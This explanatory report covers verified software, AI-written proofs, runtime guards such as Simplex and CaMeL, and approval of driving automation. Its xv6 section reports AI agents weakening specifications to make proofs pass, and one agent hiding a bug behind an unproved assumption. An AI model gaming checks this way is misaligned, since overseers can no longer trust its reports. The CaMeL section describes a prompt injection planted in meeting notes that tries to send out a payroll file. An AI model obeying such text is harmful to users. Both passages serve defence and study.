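DARPA then gave the attackers six weeks to break in, and they failed. Next it gave them complete control of the camera's partition, as if they had already broken into it. They also had all the code and documentation. They could send false data to the component that managed the mission, which checked what it received, but they could not get out of the partition or interfere with the rest of the helicopter. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the attack during a flight with people on board, and added a virus from an infected USB stick. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it handled.

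DARPA is only partly right to call the attackers' confinement a mathematical guarantee. Proof covered the kernel that separated the partitions, subject to the usual assumptions, but the evidence for most of the other software was weaker. The engineers wrote the mission manager in a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure correct behaviour, and the network component was ordinary C. An attacker who took over the network component could have tampered with messages, but encryption would have kept false commands from reaching the flight computer.

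As with partitions in an airliner, the engineers could have kept updating the camera software without changing the proof. But the method works only for requirements that separation can enforce, such as ensuring that the flight computer obeys only authenticated commands. Separation could not ensure that the camera software recognised a safe landing site if the helicopter had to choose one from the camera's pictures.

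### AI systems that write proofs

Early language models were poor at proving real software correct. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected theorems from the seL4 project. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a model small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 52% of 660 seL4 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a small model with conventional software. The model suggests the next step, Isabelle tries it, and other tools repair failed steps and discard those that lead to a contradiction. The system proved up to 78% of another set of seL4 theorems. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by 71% on average.

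Specialised systems had a clear advantage at that point. He and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed on a theorem that experts had proved in three steps. By October 2026 general models had largely caught up. *RAIN* (2026) describes a system that proves over 90% of the theorems in several collections from programs verified with Rocq, a proof checker similar to Isabelle. General coding agents also did very well on the theorems used in the comparison, and the system's main advantage over them was lower cost.

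These scores overstate how much of a new project AI could do alone. The theorems come from finished proofs, so experts had already decided what to prove and divided the work into manageable pieces. The seL4 project contains about 20,000 theorems, and a 78% success rate would leave about 4,500 for people to prove, probably the hardest ones.

A complete project is therefore better evidence. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code, runs on several cores, and was not designed with proof in mind. The proof is 1.6 million lines long and covers the compiled program down to individual processor steps. It uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of cloud computers.

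Even if both xv6 researchers worked every day, they proved about 33 lines of code per person per day. The seL4 team proved fewer than two, counting the time they spent on tools. But unlike the seL4 proofs, the xv6 proof doesn't rule out information leaks between programs or guarantee that the system will ever respond. The xv6 researchers could also build on existing processor models and methods for reasoning about several cores. Still, AI probably accounts for much of the difference in speed, since the xv6 researchers doubt that people would have been willing to do such tedious work.

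AI has also made some updates much less work. Changing one line of xv6 can move instructions throughout the compiled program and break proofs everywhere, yet an agent repaired them all within several hours each time. Changes to the specification took longer. The researchers often found problems one at a time, with about an hour between attempts. Agents sometimes worked for days without making progress, and the researchers had to start over twice on three parts of the system. As with seL4, an update takes little work if the specification and invariants still hold after it.

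Larger projects suggest that the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers used the company's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they started from existing tests that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes, and turned each test into a theorem that no input of up to 64 megabytes can cause a memory error. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. Anthropic sells Claude, but anyone with the files can recheck a proof without trusting the company.

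Mathematics provides another example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines for the proof checker Lean. Few people could have read a proof that long, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

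### Why a cheap proof still needs the right specification

Mathematicians trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis already agree on its statement, but software developers usually have to write the statement they want to prove, and they can get it wrong. Suppose a specification requires only that a sorting program produce a list in alphabetical order. A program that always produces an empty list passes, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same names as the input.

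Such mistakes also occur in real projects. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One program passed every check even though it derived encryption keys with parts in the wrong order, because no one had specified the right order. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts was worthless. It assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it would have held even if files were lost. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They then had to prove the real property.

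Agents can make the problem worse, because weakening a theorem is often the easiest way to prove it. Early in the xv6 project, agents would change a function's specification to suit the proof. One hid a bug by altering the program and adding an unproved assumption. The researchers responded by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and telling agents which files they could change. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds the same tendency in proofs about scientific software and recommends that human experts check every formal statement.

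A reviewer also needs to trust the checker. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers found errors in it, some of which could have let it accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent under close human supervision. A false proof would have to get past all the checkers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that for many recent results nobody has run them systematically.

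So AI does a large part of the work of proof, but an authority must still decide whether the developer proved the right thing. That is still much less work than reading the code. seL4's abstract specification is a third as long as its C code when both are written in the same notation, and it uses simpler ideas. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the xv6 researchers' experience supports them.

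### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs concern ordinary programs, not the behaviour of the AI models that helped write the proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending the approach to AI itself in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A developer would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. The proof could put a limit on the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

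In an invented example, an AI chooses insulin doses, and its safety specification requires glucose to stay at or above 70. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 30 to 50. If glucose is 160, the verifier can approve any dose up to 1.8 units, since 1.8 × 50 = 90 and 160 − 90 = 70. But exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers glucose by 60 after exercise, a dose of 1.8 units takes the patient down to 52. The proof contains no mistake, but it relies on a world model that left out exercise.

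The difficulty is much greater for a general assistant. To prove that its medical advice will harm nobody, the developer would need a model of what each reader knows, believes and does next. The developer would also need a definition of harm that covers bad advice, justified bad news and a joke that offends one reader in a thousand, and people disagree about such cases. A specification narrow enough to write down would miss many harms, and the developer could satisfy a very broad one only by making the assistant refuse most requests.

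Supporters can reply that many useful tasks are much narrower. An engineer can state the maximum load on a power line, the minimum distance between two aircraft or the highest permitted dose of a drug. The HACMS engineers listed a few things that must never happen, such as an unauthenticated command reaching the flight computer, and designed the system to prevent them, without defining everything that makes a helicopter safe. The world model for such tasks may still be wrong, but engineers can test it against measurements and leave a margin for error.

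The objection is therefore strong against proving a general assistant safe, but much weaker against proving limits on what it can do. The xv6 proof includes such a limit. A user can run an unproved program in a sandbox (a restricted area), and the theorem guarantees that the program can't damage the kernel or change any files except those it receives already open. The program can still print anything on the screen. The same kind of proof could guarantee that an AI agent can't delete a company's records itself, but not that it can't persuade an employee to delete them.

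## Unverified learning software behind a verified guard

Software that steers an aircraft or sends emails has to act outside a sandbox. A runtime guard lets it act until its next action could be dangerous, and then overrides it. If only the guard needs certification, the developer can replace the software behind it as often as they like.

### The Simplex design

The best-known guard is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha had begun the work partly to reduce lag. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995), Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi complained that many factories and defence systems had to keep outdated computers because upgrades were too risky. In one of their examples, researchers improved a factory process, but the line manager refused to install the change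 because the last edit to the control program had stopped production.

Backup computers did not solve this. Many critical systems ran the same program on several machines and used the majority's output. If engineers upgraded a minority of the machines, the others outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed.

Simplex instead combines an unverified advanced controller, a verified simple one, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. The simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced one.

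The clearest example in Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* is sorting a list. It pairs a slow sorting program that has been proved correct with a fast one that hasn't. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any. A verified checker then reads through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

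Aircraft already use similar designs. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, and the sophisticated controller is supposed to stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha also describes a flight guidance system that was too complex to certify above level C, although it sends commands to a level A autopilot.

### The safe region and a braking example

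*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller could take over at that moment and keep the system within the limits from then on. If a car is one metre from a wall and heading for it at motorway speed, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable. The recoverable states make up the safe region, and the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the system leaves it.

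Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake. The figures are invented. The car is d metres from the wall and moving at speed v, and its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second. Its state is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

The monitor checks every t seconds, and the learned controller could accelerate at the motor's maximum rate, a, until the next check. The monitor therefore leaves it in charge only if

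d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. With t = 0.1 seconds, a = 3 and b = 5, two successive checks might go like this.

| | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 45.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 43.2 m | Learned controller continues |
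| Second check | 43.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 44.5 m | Brakes take over |

The car needs 41.2 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 1.8 metres from the wall.

The condition doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so the developer can install a new neural network without changing the guard or repeating the calculation. But a more powerful motor would increase *a*, and the developer would have to recalculate.

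The condition does depend on the brakes. If the road is wet and b is actually 4, the same car hits the wall at about 30 kilometres per hour. The designer could assume b = 4 from the start, but the guard would then take over at 54 metres instead of 43. Assuming 2.5 to allow for worse weather would raise the distance to 84 metres. On a dry road, the learned controller would then lose about 40 metres of usable space for no benefit.

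*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for Simplex in general, where the fallback's certified region limits the unverified controller's freedom. Its method recalculates the region for current conditions during operation and chooses among several fallbacks. In the car, a guard that could reliably detect a dry road could wait until 43 metres.

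A monitor also relies on its sensors. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) notes that software can't directly observe whether a car has hit a wall. It has only the sensor's reading, and a broken sensor can make a dangerous state look safe.

Some designs don't even need a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions within each group, even though the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. The developer still has to verify the checks and the model of how the aircraft move.

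### The X-62A and its safety trips

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), learned software behind such a guard flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that algorithms from four organisations flew it in December 2022.

ACE made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air Force's announcement, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), confirms the number and adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The announcement doesn't separate changes to the learned agents from changes to the conventional code around them.

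Three layers of protection made this pace possible:

- **Safety trips.** A monitoring system that engineers had proved in the late 1990s watches more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Current reports that the team left this system unchanged when it installed the AI.
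- **Separate computers.** The AI runs on equipment that is independent of the F-16's own flight controls. After a disconnection, the aircraft flies like an ordinary F-16.
- **Pilots.** Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) explains that a specially trained instructor in the back seat can turn the AI off at any time. Someone in the front seat loads the AI from a tablet and supervises it.

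The trips also keep the X-62A within a smaller range of speeds and manoeuvres than a normal F-16. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, explain that this leaves the pilot room to recover after the aircraft crosses a boundary.

Upgrading the F-16 took more than a year and about $15 million, and engineers then flew tests to check that its controls still worked with the new equipment. After that, the team could change the AI quickly. On 9 December 2022, one AI flew the aircraft and a completely different one flew it less than two hours later. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said the safety trips let the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems.

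In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to turn the AI off during the dogfights, but doesn't say how often the automatic trips turned it off. Even 21 flights without any intervention would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 13% of flights. The tests are therefore only weak evidence that the AI was reliable, though they are good evidence that a guard makes frequent updates practical.

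### Why permission to test is not certification

The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every flight was "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. That rating applies to the whole arrangement, including the limits and the pilot ready to take over, rather than to the AI alone.

Permission for test flights covers specific flights under specific conditions. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. They assumed daylight, clear weather, fixed altitude limits, no other nearby traffic except a photography aircraft, and a safety pilot on board. They describe their analysis as only part of what an operational system would need. Airliner certification has to cover night flights, storms, busy airports and years of use by crews who did not help develop the aircraft.

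The Air Force also approves its own aircraft, so these flights set no precedent for how the FAA would judge similar software in an airliner. The same guard would not work unchanged on the combat drones the Air Force wants, because its last fallback is a pilot in the aircraft. Software or a remote operator would have to replace the pilot, and that replacement would need its own assurance evidence.

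Later tests have kept the human pilot. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that doesn't change the jet's core software. The pilot can take back control with a switch. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled interceptions of airborne targets in eight flights. Adding new equipment still took longer than adding new AI. The ground tests for the April flights took up to three months, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Those flights also tested another company's agent and new safety rules.

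### Taking over gradually

A guard that disconnects the software can spoil a manoeuvre that was only slightly too bold. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler one on the X-62A in September 2024. It calculates how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn. It then mixes two commands:

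(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the margin to the limit, and β sets how sharply the guard intervenes. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup's share would be under 1% at 500 feet from the limit, 37% at 100 feet, and 100% at the limit.

A human pilot flew the tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. The guard completed all 14 test points and kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In a separate test with a 4 g limit, the measured force exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the controls took time to respond. The overshoot was harmless, but the team's model of the aircraft had predicted none.

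### CaMeL: a guard for language-model agents

An agent that reads emails and web pages may obey instructions an attacker has hidden in them, an attack called prompt injection. Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that this gives no formal guarantee, and attackers can adapt.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, assumes that the model can be fooled and limits what happens next. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in three steps:

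1. One language model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that carries out the task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an address. It can't use any tools.
3. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs the code. It records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before every use of a tool.

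Suppose a user asks an agent to send a sales report to the client named in the notes of a meeting. An attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to send the payroll file too. The line has no effect, because the first model never reads it and the second can't send anything. If the attacker instead replaces the client's address in the notes, the program will try to send the report to the wrong person. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, and the policy doesn't allow that person to read the report, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

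Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. With its security guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an unprotected agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks.

Some of the loss is inherent in the design. If a user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the first model can't plan the task, because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to read. The agent has to come back to the user with each step or give up.

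*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the idea to teams of agents. It considers an attacker who hides an instruction in a database, which one agent reads and passes to the agent coordinating the work. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted at both stages, so it can't change what either agent does. The paper cites tests in which CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences, though it completed somewhat fewer tasks. According to the paper, this gap should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. If so, a better model would improve the guarded agent without any change to the guard.

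CaMeL is a research design, not a certified product, and developers are free to sell agents without anything like it. Users who find the extra questions annoying can easily switch to an unguarded agent that completes more tasks, or they may approve every request without reading it.

### When a new model needs no new approval

A guard removes most of the lag if the evidence supporting it holds for any model the developer might put behind it. The guarded system can then use the newest model, though it still loses some performance because the guard blocks some actions. CaMeL's loss was seven percentage points. Unlike the lag of a frozen system, this loss doesn't grow just because time passes.

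*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that would certify advanced controllers by putting most of the burden of verification on the guard. According to Sha, the developer must then show that faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the guard, that the guard always runs in time, and that the simple controller works despite the faults the design anticipates. Time and memory partitions, or a formally verified kernel like the one in the HACMS helicopter, can help with the first two requirements.

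Whether the guard's approval survives a change depends on what the developer changes.

| Change | Guard on the car | Guard like CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Still valid | Still valid |
| New equipment or tools | Recalculate for a stronger motor or different brakes | Write and check a policy for each new tool |
| New surroundings | Check the assumptions about roads and sensors | Check which sources to trust and who may read what |
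| New kind of harm | Add a limit, and a fallback that respects it | Add a rule, if the harm shows in where data goes |

The first row assumes a perfect guard. If the guard is very reliable but not perfect, the failure rate also depends on how often the model needs it. Suppose a guard fails once in 10,000 interventions, perhaps because of a bad sensor. If the model needs it once every 1,000 hours, the two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is the target for level B aircraft software. If a new version of the model needs it every hour, they fail together once in 10,000 hours, which misses even the level C target.

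An authority could deal with this by limiting how often a new model may trigger the guard. By the failure-free testing formula, 3,000 hours without an intervention would show, with 95% confidence, that the model needs the guard at most once in 1,000 hours. Testing the model alone to level B would take 30 million hours. The saving is real only if the guard is no more likely to fail in the situations the new model gets into, so the authority would still want to know what those situations are.

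### Where a guard is little help

The car and CaMeL can both fall back on stopping, which is usually safe. Many tasks have no such fallback. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may leave both sets of records unusable. In such cases, the designer has to verify a way of finishing the job safely, which can be nearly as hard as verifying the advanced software.

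A guard also needs a limit that it can check. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, but the system can still be safe because a dose is a number that the pump can cap.

Advice has no such number, because the same sentence may be right for one patient and fatal for another. A chatbot's developer could have a second model judge each answer, but that model is also learned software and would itself need to be assured. Blocking every doubtful answer isn't safe either, since a person who needed to hear "call an ambulance" would get no reply.

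CaMeL has the same gap. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that gives a false dose for a drug, the second model may repeat that dose. The summary goes only to the user, so the interpreter would let it through.

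## Driving automation: approved systems and supervised ones

In most cars that can steer themselves, the driver is the runtime guard and has to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. Because the law holds the driver responsible, regulators have often asked much less of the carmaker. A company that wants to let drivers look away usually needs specific approval first.

SAE International grades these systems by how much the driver must still do. At level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the software drives under stated conditions, and the driver may watch a film but must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area. Mercedes-Benz sold a level 3 system called Drive Pilot, Tesla sells a level 2 system, and Waymo runs level 4 taxis.

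| | Drive Pilot | Tesla's system | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The car, until it asks the driver to take over | The driver | The car |
| Where it works | Certain motorways, mostly in traffic jams | City streets and motorways | Set areas of certain cities |
| Approval before use | Germany, Nevada and California | None in the US, required in the EU | State permits where the law requires them |
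| Position in December 2026 | Dropped from new models | On sale in the US and allowed in 12 EU countries | Carrying passengers |

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. Mercedes took full responsibility for any crash that happened while the system was driving, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

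According to ArenaEV, drivers in the United States could use the system only on certain motorways in the two states, by day, in clear weather and in heavy traffic, since it needed a car in front to follow. Its top speed was 60 km/h. By 2025, German drivers could use it at up to 95 km/h, but Mercedes told Carscoops that American cars would stay at 60 "pending further regulatory approval".

Mercedes's Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 as an option in Germany, and American owners paid $2,500 a year. Few people could have bought it whatever the price, because Mercedes offered it only on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and the company sold only about 6,500 S-Class cars in the US in a year, according to Consumer Reports. Since the system worked in only two states, it probably gained a few thousand American users a year at most.

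Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in January 2026, removing the only system in America that let private owners take their eyes off the road. The company first said it would work on a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, according to WardsAuto. By November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was planning to skip level 3 and go to level 4, with production after 2030.

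Other carmakers retreated too. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the 7 Series because demand is too weak to make it profitable, and that Stellantis shelved its own in 2025.

Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with a level 2 system that helps the driver from start to destination. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, on motorways and in cities. Mercedes launched it in China first, and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Erster Hersteller in Deutschland* (2026) reports a German launch in Stuttgart before the end of the year. Mercedes could offer a much more capable product by making the driver responsible again.

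### Tesla's supervised system in the United States

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. American carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them afterwards, so Tesla can send owners new software over the internet at any time. Tesla opened FSD to all North American buyers in November 2022.

The main doubt is whether drivers actually supervise. In 2024 the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. According to the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, NHTSA had two investigations of FSD itself open when the council wrote to ministers in 2026, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn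 drivers. An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found fault. In September a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

Better software can make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. The car then crashes once every million miles. A new version makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown bored and misses one in 50. The car now crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, although the software is ten times better. Tesla's customers supervise the software without the special training that the X-62A's safety pilots had.

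### Tesla's approval in Europe

European law requires approval before a carmaker can sell even a supervised system. Tesla's system did not fully comply with the UN rules for driver assistance, partly because a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering is hard to hold to fixed limits. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39, an exemption for new technology. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom, the applicant must show that its product is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country approves the product provisionally, others may recognise that approval, and then all member states vote.

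The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW examined the system for more than 18 months. It spent over 3,000 hours on its own tests, made more than 1,000 test runs, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving.

The cost was small for a company of Tesla's size. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months' work. At that rate, 18 months would cost about €1.3 million. But Tesla called the bill extremely high, and an RDW employee then invited the company to suggest ways to reduce the work. When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough, RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.

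European buyers got the system almost three and a half years after North Americans, and the Dutch review accounts for less than half that time. The lag is hard to measure in months because RDW says the European and American versions are not comparable.

It is unclear how much safety evidence the review produced. Tesla sent European regulators a study comparing FSD cars driven by its own professional drivers to ordinary customers' cars. The study covered too few miles to compare crashes, so Tesla counted things like hard braking, honking and indicator use. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the method, and all said the study was no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW says it assessed the system independently and did not rely only on Tesla's information.

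By the summer, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". By the failure-free testing formula, that distance supports a claim of at most one such incident per 8 million kilometres. It is weak evidence about deaths, since ordinary American drivers cover about 150 million kilometres per death.

Once approved, the system has been fairly easy to change. In November RDW accepted Tesla's plan to rename it Tesla Assisted Driving and to let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. RDW judged that the changes would not affect how the car drives, so it did not need to amend the approval, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). A retrained driving network would be a harder test of incremental credit.

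The changes addressed political objections as well as technical ones. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport administration had urged the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla stopped it from speeding. Germany's transport minister backed quick approval as Tesla offered to change the name, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

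Member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that twelve have recognised the Dutch decision so far, but that the European Commission says Tesla must make further changes first. If the proposal fails, the national approvals expire after six months. If it passes, ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to allow such systems. An exemption for one company could therefore become the general rule.

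### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Traffic deaths are too rare per mile to measure with a test fleet. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far automated cars would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

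That is the easiest case, because it allows no deaths. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, the developer needs to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove a car is safe by test driving alone before they release it.

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can measure their rates much sooner. These rates are an imperfect substitute for the death rate, since a car could avoid many minor crashes and still cause a few severe ones.

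### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the best evidence of any company. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, published an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

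Those rates imply about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be as high as about 1.6, still 60% below the human rate. Differences in how people record crashes are a bigger worry. Data on human drivers are easy to get, but Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through.

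The advantage also varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. A good record in one city is therefore only partial evidence of how the system will perform in another.

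Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In September it reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is nearly the distance used in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But human drivers would average only about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo's record is much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

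Strong evidence and wide capability can therefore coexist. Waymo's cars drive through cities at night with nobody at the wheel, which Drive Pilot never did. But Waymo gives up coverage, since it runs only in areas it has prepared and nobody can buy one of its cars for a trip across the country.

Most of this evidence also came after release. Waymo started with a few cars and expanded city by city, much like the "confidence bootstrapping" that Salako and Muhammad describe. It could hardly have met a demand for tens of millions of driverless miles before its first paying passenger.

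### The cost of waiting for a better car

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), also at RAND, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They did this under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and spread. In the long run, early release saved more lives in every case, and in some cases more than half a million.

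A simplified example with invented figures shows where the result comes from. Human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars do a quarter of all driving as soon as they are allowed. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and, with experience on the road, improve steadily to 90% safer after ten years. Without that experience, they would need 15 years to improve as much.

With early release, the cars prevent 5,000 deaths a year on average for the first ten years and 9,000 a year for the next five. They have saved 95,000 lives by the time the first car is released under the waiting policy.

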